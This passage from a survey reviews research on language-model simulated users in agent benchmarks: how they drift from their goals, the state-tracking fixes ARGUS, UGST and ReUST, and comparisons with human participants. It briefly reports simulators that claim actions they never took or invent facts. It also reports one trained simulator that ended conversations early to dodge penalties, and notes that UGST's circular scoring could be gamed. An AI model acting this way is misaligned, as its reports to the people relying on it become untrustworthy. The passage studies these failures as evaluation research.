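### Kinds of goal drift

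The percentages below come from Zheng and colleagues, who used a language model to check shop conversations with τ²-bench's default simulated user. A dash means none of their criteria measures that failure separately.

| What the simulated user does | Example | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out part of the goal | Wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but asks only about the keyboard | 18.5% |
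| Accepts a forbidden outcome | Has a strict limit of $100, but agrees to pay $110 | up to 44.8% |
| Contradicts an earlier statement | Reports that a parcel never arrived, then complains that its contents were damaged | – |
| Invents facts | Has no card details in its instructions, but gives the agent a card number | 16.1% |
| Claims an action it did not take | Reports restarting the phone without using the restart tool | – |
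| Stops early | Says goodbye after the first of two bookings | 8.4% |
| Slips into the assistant's role | Offers to look up the order for the agent | up to 4.3% |

Two of the figures are upper limits because their criteria are broad. The 44.8% also includes early disclosure, which may account for most of it, and the 4.3% includes messages that mix ordinary text with commands.

An agent often can't detect these failures. If a customer falsely reports restarting the phone, a sensible agent will look for another fault and may never return to the restart that would have solved the problem.

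*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, by Mehri and colleagues, classifies the failures in about 50 conversations in which two small models played the user. The most common kind (33%) was confusion, such as asking to return two items when the instructions were to return one and exchange the other. In 12% of failures, the user ran out of turns before raising every part of its goal. In 11%, it overemphasized one part, for example by pressing for something unavailable and never moving on to the rest.

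### Why long goals are harder to follow

Most prompted simulators are stateless, which means that they keep no record of their own between turns. Before each message, the model receives the goal and the conversation so far:

uₜ ~ π( · | G, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Here G is the secret goal (z in the first section), Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation up to the previous turn, aₜ is the assistant's latest message, and π is now the simulated user's rule rather than the assistant's. In one step, the model has to work out which parts of the goal are finished, check whether the latest message has met any condition, decide what to do next, and write the reply. It has to repeat all of this on the next turn, with a longer conversation to read.

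Small error rates also compound over many steps. A simulated user that makes the right request 99% of the time, independently at each step, will get through 11 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but through 38 steps only about 68% of the time.

*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur et al., 2026) tests simulated users on 500 travel-booking tasks that take between 11 and 38 steps. In one, the customer wants a hotel room from Monday or, if that is unavailable, from Tuesday or Wednesday. They then need a train on the day the stay begins, and must ask for each hourly departure from 6 to 9 a.m. before settling for a taxi. Later bookings in a task can depend on earlier ones. For example, a sightseeing trip might start an hour after the train arrives.

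A script determines which bookings succeed, so the researchers know which requests a faithful user would make, and in what order. A conversation passes only if the user makes all of those requests with the right details and makes no others. When Qwen3-235B played the user and the assistant reported only success or failure, 72.6% of conversations passed. The pass rate fell as the number of steps rose.

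In the 137 failed conversations, a language-model judge found 152 cases where the simulated user skipped a step, switched to a fallback too soon or took tasks out of order. It also flagged early stopping in almost every failure. Teja and colleagues did not check these labels against human judgments.

The same simulated user was much more reliable with some assistants than with others. It passed 62.8% of the time when the assistant said only which booking had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt. In one conversation with the less informative assistant, the user gave up on taxis after trying three of the five car models on its list. With the other assistant, it went on to the fourth, which was available.

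Teja and colleagues explain that the assistant's replies serve as an external memory. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the rate rose to only 82.0% when the assistant listed every value tried so far. Whatever the cause, a comparison of two assistants can favour the one whose style happens to help the simulated user stick to its goal.

The evidence that conditional instructions cause trouble by themselves is weaker. Zheng and colleagues divided 114 shop tasks into four levels by the number of conditions in the goal and the number of changes to the shop's records. The default user's fidelity score was almost the same at the easiest level (70.7 out of 100) as at the hardest (69.9). An effect of conditions could be hidden, because these tasks are shorter than the travel bookings and the score also counts early disclosure, which can happen in any task.

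### Keeping a record between turns

A stateful simulator keeps a record S of its progress. It updates the record first and then writes its message:

Sₜ = Φ(Sₜ₋₁, G, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

uₜ ~ π( · | Sₜ, G, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The update rule Φ takes the old record and the latest message and produces the new record. If it works correctly, the record contains only what the model could have worked out from the goal and the conversation. Keeping the record saves the model from working this out again from the beginning every turn.

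What goes into the record matters a great deal. Teja and colleagues compared five prompts for Qwen3-235B with the assistant that reported only success or failure:

| What the prompt adds | Conversations passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.6% |
| The goal again at every turn | 64.2% |
| A written summary of attempts and outcomes, the current task and the next step | 80.0% |
| Lists of options tried and options remaining | 35.0% |
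| Both lists, the outcome of the last attempt and the next step | 93.2% |

Repeating the goal made the results worse, so losing track of the instructions was not the model's only problem. Using the lists alone gave even worse results because they did not record whether the last attempt had succeeded. In 252 of the 500 conversations, the user booked a taxi and then kept asking for the remaining car models.

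Teja and colleagues call the most successful prompt ReUST, for "Reasoning + User State Tracking", and credit the reasoning for its advantage over the lists. But ReUST also records the outcome, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the reasoning. With ReUST, the pass rate varied far less between assistants, from 90.6% to 96.0% across five styles of reply. The method needs a capable model. It lowered the pass rate of Qwen3-32B, the smallest model tested, from 25.2% to 16.8%.

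### User goal state tracking

User goal state tracking (UGST), the method that Mehri and colleagues propose, applies the same idea to the whole goal, including how the user should behave. GPT-4o splits the goal into parts of five kinds, and after every turn a language model updates a label on each part:

| Kind of part | Example | Label at the start | Later labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| User profile | Lives in New York | Aligned | Misaligned, permanently, after one contradiction |
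| User policy | Reveals little about themselves | Aligned | Misaligned, permanently, after one violation |
| Preference | Would like an aisle seat | Misaligned | Aligned once the user expresses it |
| Task objective | Book a flight | Incomplete | Attempted or complete |
| Requirement | Add a checked bag | Incomplete | Attempted or complete |

"Attempted" means the user did enough but the assistant or the system prevented success. It counts as a success in the final score, so the simulated user doesn't lose credit for the assistant's mistakes. The score is the percentage of parts with a successful label at the end, averaged over the five kinds.

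Mehri and colleagues use the labels in three stages. In the first, called steering, the simulated user receives the updated labels before it writes each message. The second stage trains models with seven or eight billion parameters to work without steering. Llama-3.3-70B, with steering, produces 1,000 conversations in which it reasons about its progress before each message, and the smaller models learn to imitate both the reasoning and the messages. The third stage uses reinforcement learning with GRPO, described in the first section, where a message earns 0.5 points for each of the five kinds of part that it satisfies.

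The largest reported gains over prompting alone were 5.4 points with steering, 11.0 after imitation and 14.1 after reinforcement learning. The last two were for Qwen-2.5-7B on a harder version of the MultiWOZ tasks, where its score rose from 61.3 to 72.3 and then to 75.4.

On τ-bench's shop tasks, the full training raised the same model's score only from 82.0 to 83.2. Steering lowered Gemma-3-27B's score on the MultiWOZ tasks from 83.0 to 73.9.

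Much of the improvement was in task objectives. On the MultiWOZ tasks, the trained Qwen model attempted or completed 98.3% of them, up from 78.4%, but it stayed consistent with only 51.8% of its profile details, down from 54.7%. Policy adherence rose from 18.0% to 34.0%, which is still low. It is also the hardest category to measure, since human annotators agreed with the automatic labels 72.7% of the time for policies, compared with 85.7% overall.

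### ARGUS and the return of the stack

ARGUS, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2026, replaces the labels with an agenda, the stack of pending items from the 2007 simulator. GPT-5.1 first converts the written goal into a user profile and a list of tasks, and stores each fallback separately with the condition that triggers it. The tasks become the first items on the stack. On every turn, a language model updates the stack with one or more of four operations:

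| Operation | Purpose | Example from a shop exchange |
|---|---|---|
| PUSH | Adds an item that has to come before the current one | The agent asks for a yes, so "confirm the exchange" goes on top |
| POP | Removes a finished item from the top | "Confirm the exchange" comes off once the customer has said yes |
| MODIFY | Rewrites an item when a condition comes true | The first choice is out of stock, so the task now accepts the second |
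| WAIT | Leaves the stack as it is | The agent writes that it is still checking |

A separate generation step then writes the message from the updated stack. Even after WAIT, the simulated user still replies.

For example, Yusuf Rossi, the τ-bench customer with the keyboard and the thermostat, has a parsed goal with a single task, which contains both exchanges, and one fallback. The fallback is to accept a keyboard without a backlight if the agent reports that no keyboard meets all his requirements.

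Suppose the agent reports that. The model controlling the stack checks whether the message completes a task, contains a request or triggers a condition. Here the fallback applies, so the model calls MODIFY, which changes the task without adding or removing any item on the stack. The task now allows a keyboard without a backlight and still includes the thermostat.

The generation step receives this stack, along with instructions to state all of a task's unfinished requests together. The simulated user might then reply that a keyboard without a backlight is fine and that the thermostat needs exchanging too. In the failed conversation described earlier, the simulated user mentioned the thermostat too late.

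In the 2007 simulator, hand-written rules updated the agenda. In ARGUS, a language model chooses the operations and can choose badly. If the model left out the thermostat when rewriting Rossi's task, no later check would restore it. ARGUS ignores operations in the wrong format without prompting the model to correct them.

### The Composite Behavioral Score

Zheng and colleagues measure fidelity with the Composite Behavioral Score (CBS), the same score out of 100 that they used to compare the reasoning and checking strategies. It combines 12 yes-or-no criteria in four groups: facts, rules, progress and format. A conversation passes a group only if it meets every criterion in it. If S₁ to S₄ are the shares of conversations that pass each group, the score is their harmonic mean:

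CBS = 4 / (1/S₁ + 1/S₂ + 1/S₃ + 1/S₄)

A harmonic mean penalises a single weak group heavily. A simulator with pass rates of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.35 has the same ordinary average, 0.80, as one with 0.80 in every group, but its harmonic mean is 0.665 rather than 0.80.

Five of the researchers also labelled a sample of conversations by hand. Overall, they agreed well with one another and with the judge, but they agreed much less on whether the user had handled a conditional instruction correctly. The score is therefore least reliable on one of the skills ARGUS is supposed to improve.

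These are the results with Qwen3-235B playing the user, as percentages:

| Tasks | CBS: default | CBS: UGST | CBS: ARGUS | Agent's success: default | Agent's success: UGST | Agent's success: ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 73.1 | 63.1 | 91.3 | 50.4 | 44.6 | 64.4 |
| Airline | 75.1 | 72.0 | 87.0 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Telephone support | 71.9 | 66.6 | 80.0 | 34.7 | 38.8 | 48.6 |
| MultiWOZ | 88.4 | 82.8 | 91.5 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 67.2 |

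ARGUS scored higher than the default user on the shop and airline tasks with all six models tested, but on MultiWOZ with only three. It also ranked first on the shop tasks when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced Qwen3-235B as the judge.

The stack is not the only source of ARGUS's advantage. ARGUS also gives the model a tidier version of the goal and more detailed rules of behaviour. When Zheng and colleagues gave both to the default user, its score with Qwen3-30B on the shop tasks rose from 65.1 to 78.0. ARGUS scored 85.6, so the additions closed about three-fifths of the gap without a stack. On the airline tasks, they closed a little under half the gap for Qwen3-30B and none of it for Gemma-3-27B.

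On the airline tasks, fidelity rose by 11.9 points while the agent's success rate fell by 4.8 points. That drop could be due to chance, since there are only 50 tasks, each run five times, but success also fell with three of the other five models. A more faithful user can make the agent's job harder because it no longer volunteers information or gives in when the agent struggles. With ARGUS, 33.6% of the agent's successes came in conversations where the user had broken a rule, compared with 48% to 61% with the default user and the other alternatives.

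The two-step design also costs more than the default user, at about 1.2 cents per conversation with Qwen3-235B compared with 0.24 cents, though less than UGST, at 2.6 cents. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained an eight-billion-parameter model to run ARGUS for about 0.1 cents per conversation. It scored 85.8 on the shop tasks and 80.7 on the airline tasks, which it had not been trained on.

The model first learned to imitate approved steps, then went through reinforcement learning, in which a judge graded each step separately. Reinforcement learning reduced invented facts and broken rules, but the model was worse at completing its goals than one trained by imitation alone, mainly because it ended conversations too soon. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the step-by-step reward caused this, because a simulated user can avoid further mistakes by ending the conversation.

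### Why UGST did worse in the ARGUS tests

UGST raised most scores in its own paper, but in the tests of ARGUS it scored below the default user in 14 of 18 comparisons across the shop, airline and MultiWOZ tasks. Using GPT-4o to split up the goals does not explain UGST's low scores, because they did not consistently improve when Zheng and colleagues replaced it with the newer model that ARGUS uses.

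A more likely reason is the difference in scoring. UGST's own score gives partial credit for each part of the goal, whereas in CBS one violation fails a whole group of criteria. CBS also has criteria for faults that UGST's labels don't cover, such as repeating the same message or ending without the proper stop marker. In the shop, UGST got stuck repeating itself in 13.2% of conversations, against 5.0% for the default user, and invented facts in 25.2%, against 16.1%. But it broke fewer of the goal's constraints (39.3% against 44.8%), which is closer to what its labels track.

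UGST's original evaluation is also partly circular, because the same kind of label steers the simulated user, supplies the training reward and determines the final score. A simulator could therefore learn to get better labels from the labelling model without following its goal more closely.

Mehri and colleagues also used older models than Zheng and colleagues and limited conversations to ten turns, which leaves less time for a user to start repeating itself. They ran reinforcement learning for 350 steps, while Zheng and colleagues trained their version of UGST for only 25, so their results for trained simulators are a weak test of the original method.

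Each team designed the score on which its own method did best, and neither result settles how well UGST works. Zheng and colleagues blame having a model rewrite its state as text, which they consider error-prone. But ReUST also rewrites its state as text, and it worked very well with large models. No one has yet compared ReUST and ARGUS on the same tasks.

### Following the script and resembling a person

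A simulated user that keeps better records follows its script more closely, but real people don't follow scripts. Teja and colleagues point out that the travel bookings in their test only move forward, while real customers go back and change earlier decisions. A simulated user that reopened its hotel booking after seeing the train times would fail the test.

Mehri and colleagues checked whether training had made their simulated users sound less natural, and found only small changes in ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. But a language model gave the ratings, and it did not compare the conversations with how real users write.

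One conversation that CBS marks as a failure looks quite natural. The simulated user was supposed to ask for a guesthouse in the city centre, or any accommodation there if there was none, then narrow the search to expensive places and take the cheapest. The agent found no guesthouse but offered two expensive hotels, and the user chose the cheaper one. According to the judge, the user should have asked for expensive hotels first, but a real customer who had just been offered two would have had no reason to ask.

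## How simulated users behave compared with people

To find out how closely simulated users resemble people, researchers need people to do the same tasks with the same assistant. The difference between the two sets of results is called the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics, where a robot that works in simulation may fail in the real world.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* measures how simulated users differ from people on τ-bench, and claims to be the first study to run the full benchmark with people as the customers.

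### People in the customer's place

The team recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Participants played τ-bench customers, reading the customer's instructions in a side panel while they chatted with the agent. They typed a stop command when they thought the task was over, then filled in a survey. The team collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks, or 495 in all. Then 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout, so differences between the conversations come from who played the customer.

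In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and, if available, the order number, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". When asked to identify the order, the participant wrote "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the participant took eight.

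### Four dimensions of behaviour

To compare all the conversations, a program searches the customer's messages for words and patterns. The team groups the results into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Manner | Length of messages and how much it varies, messages of three words or fewer, polite words, bare acknowledgments such as "ok", dashes, repeated phrases, phrases that belong to the agent's role |
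| Release of information | Share of the customer's words that come in the first two messages, length of the first message, words per message, names or numbers that look like identifiers |
| Clarification | Expressions of doubt and of certainty, questions that ask for information or an explanation, challenges such as "are you sure?" |
| Reaction to errors | Emotional words, accusations, changes of plan |

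If M is the simulated users' figure on one of these measures and H is the figure for people, their similarity is

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

The result is 100 if the two figures are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. A dimension's score is the average over its measures. In the table below, the last column applies the formula to some of the published figures:

| Measure | People | Simulated user | Similarity |
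|---|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | 7 |
| Messages with a polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | 48 |
| Identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) | 70 |
| Messages that express doubt | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) | 67 |
| Messages that express certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) | 17 |
| Messages that change the plan | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) | 61 |

The 31 simulators were weakest on manner, where none scored above 60.8. Human conversations scored 87.4 when one batch was compared with the others. Simulated customers wrote longer, politer and more uniform messages than people did.

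Several simulators came much closer to people in how they released information, with scores up to 88.9. However, this dimension mostly counts words and identifiers. It can't distinguish a customer who volunteers a postcode from one who gives it when asked, so a good score doesn't rule out the premature disclosure that Jain and Sandhu found.

During clarification, GPT-4o expressed doubt twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear, while UserLM-8B sounded far more certain than people. UserLM-8B also sometimes slipped out of the user role and introduced itself as a customer service agent.

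The figures for reactions to errors are the hardest to interpret because the program counts emotional words, accusations and changes of plan in every message, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. For example, it treats "instead" as a change of plan, but one participant used the word in an ordinary opening request to return a luggage set and get the same one "in red instead". The word lists can also miss real annoyance. In an airline task where the agent kept looking at the wrong booking, the participant just repeated "Wrong reservation". In the same task, GPT-4o apologised and suggested that the agent start with another booking.

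### How people and models rated the agent

After each conversation, participants rated the agent on eight questions, such as how efficient it was and whether they would use it again. The language models answered the same questions about the same conversations. A closer analysis of GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average, found that it rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for being human-like (on a three-level scale) and 0.83 points higher on willingness to use it again (on a five-level scale). It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

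People's judgments also often disagreed with τ-bench's reward. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0, and failed or only partly done in 33% of those that earned a reward of 1. Their ratings of efficiency and overall quality were almost the same whether the reward was 0 or 1. The reward may still have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed. Participants couldn't check the database, so some may have believed an agent that had changed the wrong item. Others may have been disappointed when an agent rightly refused something the shop's policy forbids.

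### The User-Sim Index

The team combines its results in the User-Sim Index (USI), the average of six scores out of 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

D1 to D4 are the four behavioural dimensions, in the order of the table above. Eval measures how closely the model's ratings match people's. ECE, the expected calibration error, compares the agent's success rate with the simulated user to its success rate with people. The team groups tasks by difficulty, finds the gap between the two rates in each group, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more tasks.

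| Who plays the customer | Manner | Information | Clarification | Errors | Ratings | ECE | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.069 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.122 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.196 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.206 | 69.3 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.154 | 61.7 |
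| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.9 | 68.0 | 47.0 | 43.3 | 76.1 | 0.145 | 61.5 |

These figures come from the paper's main results. An appendix gives slightly different calibration errors, which lower the human score to 92.7 and leave DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator, at 76.0.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. UserLM-8B ranked 21st of 31, although it passed as human far more often than GPT-5.6-Sol in Gul and colleagues' test. The agent succeeded less often with specialised models like this than with people. The team attributes this to the models' trouble following complex instructions rather than to greater realism.

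A single average can also hide large differences. UserLM-8B and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same index, but UserLM-8B scored 80.0 on reactions to errors and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.3. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) similarly consider most existing measures of realism too coarse.

A simulator's score also depends on the agent it talks to. When the team replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and retested five simulators, their ranking stayed almost the same. But the change of agent alone raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score for manner from 51.6 to 71.6, even though the team still compared its messages with those of people who had talked to GPT-5.2.

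The behavioural scores also have a more basic weakness, because they compare only averages. A program gets full marks for short messages if 29.0% of its messages have three words or fewer, and full marks for politeness if 15.3% contain "please", regardless of what the messages say or whether they answer the agent's questions. People average only 91.7 on the four dimensions, because groups of people differ somewhat from one another. A program tuned to match the averages could in principle score higher without understanding the conversation.

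A high behavioural score is therefore weak evidence that a simulated user is realistic, but a low score is still informative. For example, a simulated customer that almost never writes a short message differs from people in a way that an agent may have to handle. The other two parts of the index, the ratings and the calibration error, don't depend on counting words, so they don't have this weakness.

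### A prompt based on the findings

The team also tried to narrow the gap with a new prompt. It told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. They compared it with τ-bench's standard prompt on 50 of the tasks:

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
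| Words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages that express doubt | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change the plan | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

With the new prompt, GPT-5-mini became less polite and spread its information out more, as intended. But it also expressed too much doubt, and it used emotional words less often even though it was instructed to show frustration. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

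Part of that fall comes from how the index treats rare events. The share of messages with emotional words fell by only 0.6 percentage points, but this lowered the similarity score on that measure from 100 to 70. The share with dashes moved 14 points further from the human figure, but this lowered its score by only about one point because the score was already close to zero. The rise in calibration error is more worrying, since it means the agent's success rates with simulated users moved further from its success rates with people. The test covers one model and 50 tasks, so it shows only that asking for more human behaviour can backfire.

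On these 50 tasks, people used emotional words in only 1.3% of their messages, the same rate as GPT-5-mini with the standard prompt, so this measure doesn't support the claim that simulated customers lack frustration. If people were more frustrated than the model, they must have shown it in other ways, such as the curt repetition in the airline task.

### Shopping with a good or a bad assistant

ConvApparel, Google's collection of shopping conversations, tests reactions to errors more directly because it includes an assistant designed to make mistakes. Meshi and colleagues had 897 paid participants look for clothes and shoes in 4,146 conversations. Without telling participants, the team sent about four-fifths of the tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to a bad one, which misread keywords, focused on irrelevant details and searched a degraded version of the catalogue.

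After each conversation, the participants reviewed it and reported how they had felt at every turn. Frustration averaged 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one, while satisfaction averaged 0.23 and 0.38. Participants also accepted 10.8% fewer recommendations from the bad assistant, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The team then built three simulated shoppers from Gemini models. The first used only a prompt, which told it that real users aren't wordy and that it should quit if it became too annoyed. The second also received the three human conversations most similar to the current one as examples before each message. The team trained the third on the human conversations.

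To test whether the simulators could react to an unfamiliar assistant, Meshi and colleagues gave the second and third shoppers only conversations with the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. Both became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. The prompted shopper, they write, stayed "unnaturally polite and patient" even though it was allowed to quit. A simulator with access to human conversations can therefore learn something about how people respond to assistants that don't appear in those conversations, although the test included only one kind of bad assistant.

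The two better simulators were still easy to distinguish from people. The team trained a classifier to tell human conversations from simulated ones. It was right 99% of the time and gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being human. Even a simple classifier that used only single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. A simulated shopper can therefore react to a bad assistant roughly as a person would while using noticeably different words.

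The frustration measurements are less certain. A simulated shopper can't report a real feeling, so a language-model judge estimated frustration from the conversations. Its estimates correlated only weakly with people's own reports (about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). Human observers did no better, at 0.12. The judge's figures therefore compare how frustrated simulated shoppers and people sound, which may differ from how frustrated the people were.

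### People who are also acting

The people in both studies were also playing a part. The τ-bench participants didn't own an air purifier, and nothing happened to them if the refund failed. They received the goal in writing, much as a simulated user does. People paid for online tasks may also keep their messages short to finish quickly, so some of their terseness may not reflect how real customers write.

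The team also kept only the human conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort and avoided inventing facts. Someone who lost patience and abandoned the task could fail this check. In a sample of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. The people in the comparison are therefore probably more diligent than the participants as a whole, and perhaps more diligent than real customers.

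ConvApparel's participants had more freedom because they could follow their own taste, but they were not spending their own money. Google had also warned them that the assistant was an experimental prototype that might work badly, which may have made them more patient. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) describes a later collection that follows the same procedure, in which participants were told to act as naturally as possible while "pretending they were shopping for themselves".

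Both studies can show that language models and people behave differently in the same role, but neither can show how a simulated user compares with someone who really needs a refund. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) argues that assigned goals leave out one kind of behaviour. A participant told to buy a flight does not have to decide whether to buy it, while a real customer can lose interest, stall or disappear.

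### Sounding like a customer and deciding like one

Chen distinguishes communicative fidelity (sounding like a real user) from decision fidelity (making decisions like one). He studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents looking for a partner for their adult child. In 793 cases, there is a record that the parent paid.

At up to three points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model the real exchange so far and a profile of the family, and had it write the parent's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying:

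| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Resisting | 0 |
| Exploring | 1 |
| Engaging | 2 |
| Considering | 3 |
| Deciding | 4 |

The bias is the simulated message's value minus the real one's. For example, if a real parent replies "Busy" (resisting) and the simulated parent asks "How much?" (considering), the bias is 3.

Chen compared 374 conversations, using a Claude model as the simulated parent. The average bias was 0.09 for people who eventually paid and 0.40 for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages and considered a purchase in 21.9%, while simulated non-buyers resisted in 13.5% and considered a purchase in 40.1%. The model portrayed reluctant people as more interested, but no more likely to be on the point of paying. A DeepSeek model in the same role gave nearly the same averages.

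The simulated buyers differed from real buyers in a way that their small average bias hides, although Chen describes them as almost exact. The share of their messages that showed them considering a purchase rose from 33.7% to 46.6%. Since the average barely moved, they were probably also less likely than real buyers to be ready to decide.

Chen then told the simulated parents that they could be uninterested, impatient or evasive, or not respond. The bias over all customers fell from 0.24 to −0.04. It was now 0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers, so the simulated buyers had become too reluctant. The gap between the two groups hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the model had learned to act uninterested without learning who should be, and that better prompting can't solve the problem.

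That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the model couldn't know who would buy. Suppose 100 customers have had identical conversations so far. The half who will buy now ask about the price (stage 3), and the half who won't now refuse (stage 0). The best a simulator can do from the conversation alone is to ask about the price half the time and refuse half the time. Its average stage of 1.5 is too high for the non-buyers and too low for the buyers, so it has a gap of three stages by Chen's measure, even though it reproduces the 100 customers perfectly as a group.

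Real customers know how much they want to buy. This is part of the secret goal described in the first section, but Chen's simulated parents never received it. Chen argues that the simulator doesn't lack information because it has the same conversation as the customer, which overlooks this difference. After the new instruction, simulated non-buyers were slightly too keen and simulated buyers slightly too reluctant, as one would expect from a simulator that gets the group as a whole about right but can't distinguish between its members. The instruction may therefore have worked better than Chen suggests. A fairer test would include each parent's willingness to pay in the simulator's instructions.

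Two of Chen's other results don't depend on knowing who will buy. With the ordinary prompt, simulated customers were too keen on average and too easily impressed by a sales pitch. After a pitch, real customers considered buying in 45.3% of cases and simulated ones in 75.2%. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A sales agent trained on these simulated customers could greatly overestimate how well pitching works.

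These results come from one company and one culture, where parents may refuse indirectly out of politeness. A language model assigned all the stages, and no person checked a sample. If the model tends to read short messages as resistance, part of the difference comes from writing style. The gap was similar when a DeepSeek model assigned the stages, but both models could make the same mistake.

Chen compared messages only at points where the real customer had written one, so despite its title, the paper doesn't measure whether simulated customers stop replying. In the Hindustan Times opinion article *When AI plays the customer*, software engineer Spurthi Tallam suggests checking simulated users against a company's own records, including unanswered messages, dropped calls and chats that people abandoned after one turn. Tallam also wants separate results for each language, having found no published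 comparison of simulated and real users in any Indian language. In the τ-bench study, 89% of the participants spoke mainly English.

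## What the choice of simulated user does to benchmark scores

Benchmark scores obtained with a simulated user can mislead in three ways. They can depend on which model plays the user, differ from the scores the same assistants would get with human users, and rank assistants in the wrong order. Scores with the first two faults may still rank assistants correctly.

### Changing the model that plays the user

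*Lost in Simulation* reports a simple test on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks. GPT-4o was always the agent, and four models took turns as the customer, with three runs each:

| Model playing the customer | GPT-4o's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% ± 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% ± 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% ± 3.5 |

The rates differ by up to nine points. Sonnet 4.5 may have done better because it is more capable or because its training data included the published tasks, but the researchers could not tell which. Jain and Sandhu used seven customer models and newer tasks, and found a spread of 15.2 points.

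Individual agents can gain much more. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes the training of a language model of that name, tests four agents on τ²-bench with three Claude models as the simulated customer. GLM-4.5-Air completed 57.0% of retail tasks with Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Sonnet 5. All four agents scored highest with Sonnet 5 in every domain, and Rufus-Air's headline results also use Sonnet 5. Comparing those results with an older score obtained with Sonnet 4 would give Rufus-Air an unfair advantage.

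The customer's prompt may matter too, but the evidence is weaker. In another test in *Lost in Simulation*, the simulated customer was told to use polite words sparingly. GPT-4o's success rate on 18 tasks, run five times each, fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and the number of successes changed on 11 of the tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that task difficulty depends on the prompt. However, the fall amounts to three conversations out of 90, and if the tasks' underlying success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, about 11 tasks would change when rerun with the same prompt.

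*J-tau* (2026) compares two Japanese versions of the benchmark and finds that the simulated user causes fewer failures in one of them, especially on shop tasks. It attributes this to their different system prompts, though the versions may also differ in other ways.

### The same tasks with people

The main study in *Lost in Simulation* had about 340 participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each played the customer in four shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers removed names and personality traits from the instructions so that participants would write as they normally do.

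The researchers chose the 18 tasks after a trial in which GPT-4o played both customer and assistant in every shop task five times. They sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and picked three from each level. The average success rate with the simulated customer is 50% by design.

They then calculated an expected calibration error, the measure that the User-Sim Index later borrowed:

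ECE = Σ wᵢ · | hᵢ − sᵢ |

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its rate with the simulated customer, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. An ECE of 15 points means the two rates differ by 15 points at a typical level.

With American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations, and the ECE was 15.1 points. On tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. These errors partly cancel, so the overall simulated and human success rates differ by less than five points.

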